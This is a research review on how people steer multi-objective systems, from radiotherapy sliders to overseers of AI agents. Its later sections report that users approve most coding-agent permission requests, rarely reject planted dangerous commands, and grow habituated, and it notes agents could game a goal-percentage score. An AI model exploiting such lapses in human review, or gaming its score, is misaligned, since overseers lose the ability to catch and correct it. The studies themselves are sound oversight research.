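Few experiments come close to testing this. Afsar and colleagues surveyed 48 experiments on interactive methods, half of which tested only one method. Only three compared an interactive method with a non-interactive one, and in all three a formula or a program replaced the decision maker. The non-interactive methods were a posteriori, so nobody set weights in advance. Thirty of the 48 experiments involved people, but 18 of these had just one participant, who was often an author of the paper. Experts in the problem took part in only four.

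Corner and Buchanan ran a more direct comparison in *Experimental consideration of preference in decision making under certainty* (1995). University students worked on a problem with three criteria and continuous variables, so there were infinitely many options between any two. The study compared SMART, in which people set weights in advance, with a form of free search called NAIVE.

Corner and Buchanan checked how well the ranking implied by each method agreed with an outside measure, the holistic ranking each student made by judging whole options without a formula. Suppose the office manager ranks the policies B, A, C, D by feel, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rank them A, B, C, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Free search produces no formula, so its implied ranking has to come from what people chose.

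In the experiment, SMART and free search both agreed with the holistic rankings significantly better than the other techniques did. The difference Corner and Buchanan report between the two is that people preferred free search. This preference matters for whether overseers will keep using a method, but it is weak evidence about the quality of their choices.

Corner and Buchanan also found that a value function could capture how some students ranked the options, but not how others did. They suggest that, for small problems, an analyst should find out which group the decision maker belongs to before choosing a method. An organisation could do something similar with its overseers. If a manager's choices over a few weeks all follow one formula, an engineer can fix the formula and stop asking the manager to choose. If they don't, the manager may have preferences the formula can't capture, or may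 be choosing carelessly. Free search accommodates both, but only preferences of that kind are a reason to use it.

A holistic ranking is also an odd standard for judging these methods, because people wouldn't need a method if their unaided judgement were reliable. Unaided judgement is probably a reasonable guide with three criteria, which a person can hold in mind together, and a much poorer one with ten.

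The follow-up, *Capturing decision maker preference* (Corner and Buchanan, 1997), added Zionts and Wallenius's trade-off questions and drew a random sample of business undergraduates. Afsar and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment, with 84 students in four groups of 21 and a production planning problem. Corner and Buchanan took account of the order of the methods and recorded how long people took, how easy they found each method to use and understand, how much they trusted it, and whether they would use it again. This is close to the design a test of steering would need. The abstract reports no winner among the three methods.

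A recent experiment comes nearer to steering a system in use. Song, Gebhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation*, asked 12 people to arrange seven virtual windows around them in a mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on a real or scanned room. The five objectives included less strain on the neck and shoulders, and keeping each window near related objects, such as a music player near a phone. People used three methods in varying order, always starting from the same Pareto-optimal layout:

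- With the manual method, they moved windows until they were happy.
- With Pareto selection, they moved one to three windows, and the computer switched to the closest layout on a ready-made front.
- With Song and colleagues' own method, the computer also inferred from each move which objectives the person cared about most, and searched the front again with those given priority.

The last method needed significantly fewer manual moves than the other two. Ratings of the overall experience did not differ significantly, though they tended to be more favourable for the new method. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

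To check the objectives, Song and colleagues let people arrange the windows however they liked in one task and required them to pursue the computer's five objectives in another. The free task is more realistic because people may want something that nobody has turned into a score. All three methods had the same objectives and starting point, which a fair test requires, but none used weights fixed beforehand, so the experiment only compares ways of steering.

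### Sliders against manual planning

Radiotherapy provides the best evidence from real work. In conventional planning, a specialist called a planner or dosimetrist gives the computer objectives with weights and limits, looks at the resulting dose, then adjusts the settings and tries again. In multicriteria planning, the computer first prepares a library of Pareto-optimal plans. A clinician then moves a slider for each objective and watches the dose change as the software blends the stored plans.

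Conventional planners change their weights repeatedly rather than fixing them once, but they can't see the Pareto front and have to wait after every change. When interactive steering beats conventional planning, that mostly shows that steering is quicker when people can see the front.

Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, gave the sliders to three novices who had practised on five cases. For each of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, a novice made a plan, and the researchers compared it with the conventional plan the patient had received. Planners with at least five years' experience had made the conventional plans. Two oncologists then rated all the plans without knowing which was which.

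The novices' plans scored 3.6 out of 5 for general quality and the conventional plans scored 3.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the oncologists saw the two side by side, they preferred the conventional plan 60% of the time. But the novices took 43 minutes on average, including about 20 at the sliders, while the conventional plans took about 205 minutes.

Novices nearly matched experts in a fifth of the time, which is impressive, but they had help. The researchers built the slider template using experience from the conventional plans, and a table with coloured markers showed the novices which clinical criteria a plan met. The two groups also used different software, so the sliders may not fully explain the novices' results.

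Much also depended on the list of objectives. The novices' plans gave less radiation to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour, and the estimated risk of a dry mouth based on that gland fell from 27.1% to 18.7%. The estimated risk of swallowing problems barely changed (35.4% and 36.9%). Kierkels and colleagues had expected this, because no slider controlled the dose to the structures involved in swallowing.

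A study of 30 patients with stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used more evenly matched planners. A dosimetrist with 16 years' experience made the conventional plans, and one with 13 years' experience prepared the multicriteria plans in the same software. Two oncologists then used the sliders. Median active planning time was 37.3 minutes with multicriteria planning and 90.8 minutes without it. Most doses to healthy organs were also lower. For instance, the median of the highest dose to the spinal cord fell from 31.7 to 27.6 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

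The trade-off was a slightly less even dose across the target. The homogeneity index, which is 0 for a perfectly even dose, rose from 0.064 to 0.093. All plans still met the clinical requirements. A blind comparison by oncologists could show whether the trade-off was worthwhile, but this study compared the plans by their doses.

The time saving was also measured in active planning time, which covered the planner's work, such as setting up parameters and adjusting structures. The list of what counted doesn't include the oncologists' time at the sliders. So the study measured how much work steering saves the engineer, but not how much it requires of the overseer.

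Another weakness of comparisons with manual planning is that manual plans vary enormously. Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration*, describe a study in which planners around the world made 125 plans for the same prostate patient. Quality differed widely and had no meaningful correlation with the planner's experience, education or confidence. In another study, 40 planners within one institution got scores from about 80 to 136. A new method could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on whose plans it is compared with.

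### Does it matter who moves the sliders?

In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) avoided a weak comparison by comparing physicians with dosimetrists who also had sliders. The dosimetrists had already used multicriteria software to plan treatment for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer, following the physicians' written prescriptions. For the study, physicians who had treated these patients made new plans themselves, with the same beam directions and without seeing the old plans. Brain cases needed an average of 15 sliders and prostate cases 9.

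In this test, the physician, who has the authority to decide, has direct control and no longer relies on someone else to interpret a written preference correctly. Müller and colleagues expected direct control to help because a physician may otherwise accept a plan that meets every stated goal without knowing that a better compromise was available.

Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was theirs. A second physician, who had not made any of the plans, also judged the prostate cases.

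| Judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning physician, brain | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Planning physician, prostate | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician, prostate | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians preferred the dosimetrists' plans to their own by 12 to 5. The differences were not statistically significant, most preferences were slight, and all the plans were acceptable. But if direct control reliably led people to the trade-off they wanted, we would expect the physicians to prefer their own plans two weeks later. Some of this may be noise, since clinicians can disagree with their own earlier ratings. The second physician also leaned the other way, so which plans count as better depends on who is judging.

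The plans did differ in their trade-offs. For prostate cancer, the physicians spared more of the rectum and bladder from high doses and accepted slightly less coverage of the target area. For brain tumours, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem, and no single pattern of compromises held across all patients. For one brain tumour patient, the physician wanted neither plan and asked for one halfway between them.

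The physicians also seemed to learn from the sliders. One remarked during a session, "that was a good deal", and Müller and colleagues report that seeing the trade-offs improved the physicians' understanding of each case. This benefits oversight even if the resulting plans were no better.

Steering took the physicians about 10 minutes for a prostate plan and 16 for a brain plan. With practice, the prostate average fell from 13 minutes for the first five plans to 7 for the last five. Müller and colleagues estimate that a physician normally spends about 7 minutes on a prostate plan and 20 to 25 on a brain plan, so steering saved physicians some time only on the harder brain cases. The steering times were recorded, but the estimates for normal practice came from staff interviews and published averages. The favourable comparison also uses only the later, faster half of the steering sessions.

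### Sliders against a good recipe

A radiotherapy rule set in advance can still adapt to the patient. Krayenbuehl, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of an automated knowledge based treatment planning system*, tested software that works from a template of goals and priorities. The template might give high priority to keeping the average dose to a salivary gland below 22 gray, and medium priority to getting it below 15. The software also adjusts for difficult anatomy, lowering an organ's priority from high to medium if more than 25% of the organ overlaps with the target, and to low if more than 50% does.

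The researchers adjusted the template on five patients until all five plans met the clinical goals. They then used it on 50 others with head and neck cancer, changing only the target doses and allowing one optimisation per patient. Two oncologists compared ten of the automated plans with the manual plans the clinic had used, again without knowing which was which, and preferred the automated plan in 80% of cases. In 64% of all cases, the automated plan cut the average dose to at least one organ by more than 20%, while the manual plan did so in 12%. Working time fell from 48.5 minutes to 3.8.

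The dose in the manual plans fitted the target's shape better, and the oncologists described the two sets of plans as close. Philips, which makes the software, was one of the two institutions behind the study. Still, a fixed recipe comfortably beat experienced planners who could adjust everything.

Kierkels and colleagues cite a study by Voet and colleagues in which physicians chose automated head and neck radiotherapy plans over manual ones in 97% of cases. The software handled the objectives in a fixed order of priority and produced a single plan rather than a Pareto front to explore.

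Oncologists preferred preset plans to manual ones in 80% and 97% of cases, but preferred the novices' slider plans to manual ones in only 40%. This indirect comparison doesn't establish that presets are better than sliders, because the studies took place in different hospitals with different manual planners, and Kierkels and colleagues deliberately had novices use the sliders. A direct test would have the same clinicians judge plans made both ways for the same patients, which none of these studies did.

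The studies also differ on how much skill steering takes. Krayenbuehl and colleagues argue that navigating a front requires considerable experience, especially for head and neck cancer. In the study by Kierkels and colleagues, novices managed it for this cancer after five practice cases, though they had a good template.

More recent automation can interpret a physician's written goals for each patient. Maniscalco and colleagues built a system of seven AI agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.2. A separate model first predicts what dose is achievable for the patient. The agents then examine the current plan, propose changes, check them and carry them out in the clinic's planning software. One agent can reject another's proposal, such as one that removes the goal of covering the tumour. The system ran five rounds on each of 60 past cases without human help.

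The agents' plans met 89.8% of the dose criteria on average, compared with 85.2% for the plans the patients had received. All the gain came from treatments with beams from fixed directions, where 25 of 30 plans improved and none got worse. In treatments where the machine rotates around the patient, 10 of 30 plans improved and 12 got worse.

This score is a less independent measure than a blind judgement, because after each round the agents received the percentage of clinical goals that the current plan met and worked to meet more of them. A human planner may have knowingly missed one goal by a little to gain something the goals didn't cover. A near miss also lowers the score as much as a bad miss. Maniscalco and colleagues matched the tumour coverage of the two plans, which removes one way of gaming the score but not the others.

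Their system lets a clinician give feedback between rounds, which the planning agent then takes into account, but they did not use this feature in the evaluation. Running the same 60 cases with and without it would have been very close to the experiment this topic needs: a comparison of goals set beforehand with goals adjusted along the way, using an overseer and a working AI agent.

### From patients to AI agents

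Nobody seems to have published a trial in which some overseers steer an AI agent while others fix its weights in advance. The brachytherapy case with Active-MoSH compared ways of asking for a preference and had a single expert, so it isn't a substitute for such a trial. Any answer for AI agents has to be inferred from studies of students, headset users and cancer clinics.

The radiotherapy results on speed should carry over best to AI agents. With a precomputed front, people can find an acceptable compromise in minutes, and with a good template they need little practice. An overseer choosing from an agent's stored set of policies is in much the same position.

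The results on quality are harder to transfer. Oncologists know from long training how a given dose affects a kidney, and they have clinical guidelines on which doses are dangerous. An overseer who reads that a policy scores 50 on quiet has no such background. The average of two treatment plans is also close to a deliverable plan, so the sliders move smoothly and a physician could sensibly ask for that average. Averaging policies A and C, however, produces a noisy day followed by an unproductive one. Finally, clinicians choose a plan before treatment starts and have time to check it, while an overseer may be changing the behaviour of an agent that is already at work.

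One feature does match closely. A template for 50 patients resembles fixed weights that apply every day, and a physician who plans each patient separately resembles an overseer who steers. A simple model shows when each should do better. Suppose the best setting varies from case to case around an average, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{case}}$. A fixed setting is off from that average by $b$. An overseer who steers aims at the best setting each time but misses it by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{steer}}$. If the harm grows with the square of the miss, steering does better on average when:

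$$\sigma_{\text{steer}}^2 < b^2 + \sigma_{\text{case}}^2$$

Suppose the best target for quiet in the office varies by 10 points from day to day, and the fixed target is 5 points off. The right-hand side is then 5² + 10² = 125. Steering is better than keeping the fixed target for a manager whose daily choices miss by 10 points, since 10² = 100 is less than 125, but worse for one who misses by 15, since 15² = 225.

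A rule that adapts to the case makes steering harder to justify. Suppose an engineer connects the agent to the office calendar so that it aims for more quiet on days with meetings. If this predicts most of the variation and leaves only 5 points unexplained, the right-hand side falls to 25 + 25 = 50, and the manager is worth consulting only if their error is below about 7 points. In radiotherapy, the rules about overlapping organs also adapt to each case, which may partly explain why a single template did so well.

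Under the model, steering should be worthwhile where the right trade-off varies for reasons that no rule can capture but a person can judge it accurately. Brain tumours seem a better candidate than prostate cancer, because the physicians' compromises differed more from patient to patient. However, the study by Müller and colleagues had only 12 patients, too few to show whether this made steering worthwhile. These studies also don't justify treating $\sigma_{\text{steer}}$ as a constant, because the physicians planned a couple of dozen cases at most, and an overseer may face that many choices in a week.

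## When do overseers tire, contradict themselves or stop looking?

A small rise in the overseer's error can remove the advantage of steering; in the office example, an increase from 10 points to 12 is enough. It is hard to establish whether people get careless over time, partly because researchers use "fatigue" to mean several different things.

Mental effort is what a choice requires of a person while they make it, and tiredness is what they report feeling afterwards. Neither implies that their answers get worse, which can only be judged against a standard for good answers. People may also stop early, accepting an option before seeing better ones, without having tried hard or felt tired. The manager could find the choice between A, B and C exhausting and still choose well every Friday for a year, or find it effortless because they had stopped reading the scores.

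### More time, less tiredness

In *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) gave 164 economics and business students in Málaga a problem with an economic, a social and an environmental objective. Each student used one of three methods: 64 used E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a poor solution and improves on it; 56 used the reference-point method; and 44 used NIMBUS, in which people say which scores may get worse. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

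| | E-NAUTILUS | Reference point | NIMBUS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt tired | 2.95 | 4.25 | 4.34 | 0.0001 |
| Needed too many rounds | 3.21 | 4.23 | 4.37 | 0.0006 |
| Had to work hard | 3.84 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 0.01 |
| Needed a lot of mental activity | 4.29 | 4.83 | 4.73 | 0.12 |
| Felt frustrated | 3.51 | 3.92 | 4.22 | 0.12 |
| Satisfied with the chosen solution | 5.14 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 0.007 |
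| Average time in seconds | 966 | 813 | 844 | not given |

The E-NAUTILUS group felt least tired, although their sessions, including the questionnaire, lasted at least two minutes longer than the other groups'. They also went through more rounds. All of them reached the fourth round, while about 45% of NIMBUS users and 36% of reference-point users stopped before it. So a method that takes more time or more rounds isn't necessarily more tiring.

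Afsar and colleagues think E-NAUTILUS is less tiring because users don't have to give anything up along the way. That is plausible, but E-NAUTILUS users also picked from a list, while the others had to supply numbers. The E-NAUTILUS users knew from the start how many steps to expect, and they found their method easier to learn. The experiment compared whole methods, so it can't show which of these features made E-NAUTILUS less tiring.

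NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution, even though 43% of them started over at least once, compared with 18% of reference-point method users and 9% of E-NAUTILUS users. The researchers suggest that NIMBUS is better for fine adjustments. They did not analyse the solutions, so it is unknown whether the more satisfied students chose better solutions.

The students also explained why they stopped. With NIMBUS, 40 of 44 stopped because they had found a solution they liked. With the reference-point method, 16 of 56 gave reasons that amounted to failure, such as being unable to change the results. Eight E-NAUTILUS users stopped because they had completed the planned number of steps. A session log would record only that each person stopped. Similarly, if nobody has touched the cleaning agent's setting for a month, the manager may be content with it or may have given up.

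Afsar and colleagues propose starting with E-NAUTILUS to find a promising region, then switching to NIMBUS to settle on a solution, which would combine the strengths of both methods, but they have not tested this. Buchanan (1994) examined a two-stage approach with 24 management students. Their preferences among three methods varied significantly, so one sequence may not suit everybody.

### Preferring one washing machine, then the other

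Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, observed 72 management students in Helsinki using free search. In each round, a student named the values they hoped for, the computer showed a row of options leading toward those values, and the student picked the one they liked best. They chose first among 33 washing machines, described by price, washing time and electricity use, and then among 43 real homes for sale, described by five criteria. Many of the students were looking for a home at the time.

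The students stopped after an average of 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes. Even in so few rounds, 32% reversed a preference at least once when choosing washing machines, and 18% did when choosing homes. One student saw machine 7 ($473 and 65 minutes a wash) in the same row as machine 32 ($395 and 76 minutes) and picked machine 7. In the next round both appeared again, and the student picked machine 32. Two of the researchers suspected that such students weren't taking the task seriously, but they reversed preferences too when they tried it themselves.

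Six students reversed a preference in both problems. We would expect about four if reversals were spread at random, so there is little sign that some people are inconsistent by nature.

Korhonen and colleagues explain the reversals and the quick stopping with prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge an option by its gains and losses relative to a reference, here the option they currently have, and that they give losses more weight than gains.

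The three office policies can show how this works. Suppose the manager counts a change in work point for point, but counts a change in quiet as 8 times the square root of its size, so that the first few points matter most. Losses are then multiplied by a number $\lambda$:

| Switch | Change in work | Change in quiet | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −40 | +30 | +3.8 | −36.2 |
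| B to C | −30 | +40 | +20.6 | −9.4 |
| C to A | +70 | −70 | +3.1 | −63.9 |

When gains and losses weigh the same, the manager switches from A to B to C and back to A, and every switch feels like an improvement. When losses count double, no switch is attractive, so the manager keeps whichever policy is running. The square root causes the cycling, and the extra weight on losses stops it. Korhonen and colleagues construct a similar example with four options, in which a person cycles when losses weigh 7.5% more than gains and never switches when they weigh more than one and a half times as much.

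This explanation has the advantage of not relying on fatigue, since two rounds are hardly exhausting. The direct evidence for it is weaker. A simple version of the theory fitted the choices of 39 of the 45 students who made enough choices about homes to test. But an ordinary weighted sum also fitted 19 of those 39, and a model with ten adjustable weights can easily fit a handful of choices.

Indifference is another possible explanation. A student who liked machines 7 and 32 equally still had to pick one, and might pick the other next time. Korhonen and colleagues accept that this needs further study. They are more doubtful that the students were exploring, because there were only two rounds. But someone can pick a machine in the first round just to see what the computer offers next.

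Asking students about their reversals would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers never told them about the reversals. If the manager preferred C to B on Tuesday and now prefers B to C, software for overseers could show both choices and ask whether something has changed. The reversal may be a slip, a choice between options the manager likes about equally, or a response to new circumstances, and only a slip needs correcting.

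The final choices also bear on the argument that fixed weights can't reach every good option. In the washing-machine problem, 42 of 72 final choices were convex-dominated, like policy B. However, 12 of the 22 Pareto-optimal machines were convex-dominated, so choosing at random among the 22 would have produced about 39 such choices. For the homes, which the students cared about more, only 4 of 71 final choices were convex-dominated, compared with about 18 expected from random choice. Suitable weights could therefore have selected nearly every home that people chose, but fewer than half of the machines.

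### Do people decide worse later in the day?

An overseer may make hundreds of choices. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which a person repeatedly chooses between described options. Fatigue can be hard to detect in such a series because people are also learning. Under the logistic rule from earlier, a spread of 20 gave the manager an 80% chance of picking the policy that was worth 28 points more. If practice reduces the spread to 15, the chance rises to 87%, and if tiredness later increases it to 30, the chance falls to 72%. A researcher who compared only the averages for the first and second halves might see no change.

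Consistency is also a poor substitute for accuracy. A tired manager who ignores quiet and always picks the policy with the higher score for work will never contradict themselves, but the choices will no longer reflect what the manager wants.

Most of the evidence from real work concerns decision fatigue, a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*). *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts the best-known example, in which prisoners appearing before Israeli parole boards had a better chance of parole early in the day and again after lunch. Other researchers found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One of them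 analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that they were less accurate when analysts issued many in a day.

Cases also change during the day, which makes fatigue hard to identify. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied calls to a Swedish medical advice line in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. People who ring in the evening may be more seriously ill, or may have found their local clinic closed, although the rise also resembles decision fatigue, since sending a caller to hospital is the easy, cautious choice.

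So Andersson and colleagues compared nurses working at the same time. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls. Nurses who had just started had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Callers reached either group more or less at random. Before seeing the data, the researchers registered their predictions that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it.

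None of the four tests supported decision fatigue. The comparisons used between 2,779 and 9,648 of the dataset's 231,076 calls. The team reports that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the calculation allowed for effects of 10 points or more on a scale from 0 to 4, which makes any realistic effect look like no effect.

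Tired nurses rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from roughly 0 to 0.10. This rules out the effect of 0.20 that the team designed the study to detect, though a small effect remains possible. The nurses had software to guide them, and nobody checked whether their ratings were correct. The result is good news for an overseer who makes a couple of dozen considered choices a day, but it is less informative about someone who has to respond to a prompt every minute.

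### When approval becomes a habit

Software developers now face such prompts daily. Coding agents, which write and run programs for them, often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

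A high approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped looking. Suppose 3% of an agent's requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

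This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, but fatigue explains only part of it. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. The later drop may also have another cause. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic alternative.

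Developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

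The same survey shows why effort and workload need separate measures: supervision can be demanding even when there is less work to do. Agents reduced the workload for 83% of developers, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half the respondents reported both.

It is harder to find out whether attention declines over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

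Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that they can't rule out an improvement in the agents' code. Their main argument is that the reviewers who approved more also commented less, but better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to comment on. The lower approval of human code doesn't rule out this explanation either, because only the agents had received updates. Planting an error every few weeks would have been more informative than collecting thousands of ordinary reviews.

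Overseers who do look at a request sometimes can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user is agreeing to whatever code the file contains, which they can't learn by reading the request more carefully.

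Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue instead. If the office manager clicks "yes" to vacuuming forty times while trying to finish a report, an agent that learns from approvals will conclude that the manager cares little about quiet. It will then vacuum more, even though the manager may have clicked "yes" only out of fatigue.

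### What helps, and what does it cost?

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways to do this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group set their own rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

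| | Asked about everything | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote their own rules faced far fewer requests but blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked about everything. They saved little time, because they also had to set the rules, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

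The rules mostly postponed the decision, because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. It is unclear why, but having set the rules, they may have assumed that anything reaching them was already fairly safe. Stricter people also didn't see requests for the actions they had ruled out with "never", but this can't fully explain the result, because the total blocking rate was lower too. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show how rules would affect someone who faces hundreds.

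Anthropic's remedy is to let a model decide which commands to block. In its experiment, automatic review blocked 89% of the planted commands that testers had seen, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. However, the remaining 11% would go through without anyone having a chance to notice, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Such a model is also better suited to enforcing limits than to choosing trade-offs, because it can detect a command that deletes a database but cannot determine which trade-off a manager would prefer.

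Another option is to ask overseers about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be the normal way to ask for a change, but people evidently don't approve everything. Steering resembles approving a plan because one choice covers many actions, so there is reason to hope overseers would give it more thought. Nobody has tested this by planting bad options among an agent's policies.

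Such a test would be easy to build with a dominated policy. The software could occasionally ask the manager to choose between B and D, which is worse on both scores, and run B whatever the answer. Someone choosing at random would pass five of these checks in a row only about 3% of the time. However, the checks use up some of the attention they are meant to measure, and a manager could pass them all by glancing at the scores while giving no thought to the harder choice between B and C.

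## How far do the starting point and the menu decide the choice?

Even a rested overseer who reads every score can choose a different policy depending on which policy was running at the start and which alternatives the software displayed. An engineer usually decides both before the overseer arrives.

Anchoring is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the office manager would, after long thought, want a score of 70 for quiet, but in practice moves the slider only 80% of the way there from wherever it starts. The manager stops at 60 when the slider starts at 20, and at 74 when it starts at 90. This error shrinks with repeated visits, since a manager who comes back the next day and starts from 60 will get to 68, unless the software returns the slider to its default every morning.

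Loss aversion, the extra weight on losses that may explain why the washing-machine students stopped so soon, is more stubborn, because every move along the Pareto front loses something. Suppose three managers in three identical offices all think a point of quiet is worth 1.4 points of work. By that measure A is worth 118, B 120 and C 146, so all three should run C. But suppose they count losses double when deciding whether to switch:

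$$\text{A to C: } 1.4 \times 70 - 2 \times 70 = -42 \qquad \text{B to C: } 1.4 \times 40 - 2 \times 30 = -4$$

The other four switches are unattractive too, so each manager keeps the policy the office started with, even though all three want the same thing.

An overseer may be right to keep the starting point, because switching may have drawbacks and a default may be the considered advice of somebody who knows the agent well. To find out how much the starting point itself matters, a researcher has to assign starting points at random and see whether people's final choices differ.

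### One experiment, two results

*The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested whether the starting point affects the final choice, using a production scheduling problem with three objectives and a continuous range of solutions. Some people used the Zionts–Wallenius method, which infers weights from trade-off questions, and others used free search. The starting point anchored people who used Zionts–Wallenius but had no significant effect in free search. Buchanan and Corner suggested that a method's structure determines how strongly it anchors people.

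The experiment found a significant effect for one method but not for free search, though researchers often cite the result as if it covered all interactive methods. There may still be an effect with free search that was too small for the experiment to detect. A significant result for one method and a non-significant one for the other also doesn't establish that the two methods differ.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, point to a difference between the methods that might explain the results. Zionts–Wallenius works from a current solution, and the person keeps choosing directions of improvement until none appeals, whereas free search has no fixed start. Steering resembles both, because the overseer can jump to any policy but one is always already running. So the experiment doesn't tell us which result to expect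 from an overseer.

### Weights set in advance have anchors too

Anchoring can affect fixed weights as well as interactive steering, because the questions used to set weights also have starting points. People begin by rating the least important objective in SMART and the most important one in Swing, a similar method. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier test by Rezaei in which the true weights were known. With both methods, people gave too much weight to the less important objectives and too little to the more important ones.

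Sun and colleagues studied the trade-off procedure, which comes from Keeney and Raiffa's book. They asked 336 people online to imagine renting an apartment. The monthly rent could range from 600 to 1,500 euros, the commute from 5 to 15 kilometres, and the walk to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. In the procedure, people identify changes that they value equally. One participant said that shortening the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres was worth as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,000 euros, and that bringing the shops from 500 to 100 metres away was worth a cut from 1,500 to 1,200.

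With the participant's value function for rent, these answers give weights of 0.600 for rent, 0.250 for the commute and 0.150 for the shops, so the commute is 1.67 times as important as the shops. But the participant also said that the closer shops were worth as much as shortening the commute from 15 kilometres to 10, which had half the value of the full improvement in the commute. That answer makes the commute twice as important as the shops and changes the weights to 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

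The answers of the whole group differed in the same direction:

| What people compared the other attributes with | Weight on most important | Weight on middle one | Weight on least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| The least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both (best–worst trade-off) | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The differences between the first two rows are statistically significant and can change a decision. When Sun and colleagues used each person's weights to rank sets of five simulated apartments, the rankings from the two versions had an average Kendall's tau of 0.69, which means that on average one or two of the ten pairs of apartments were in a different order.

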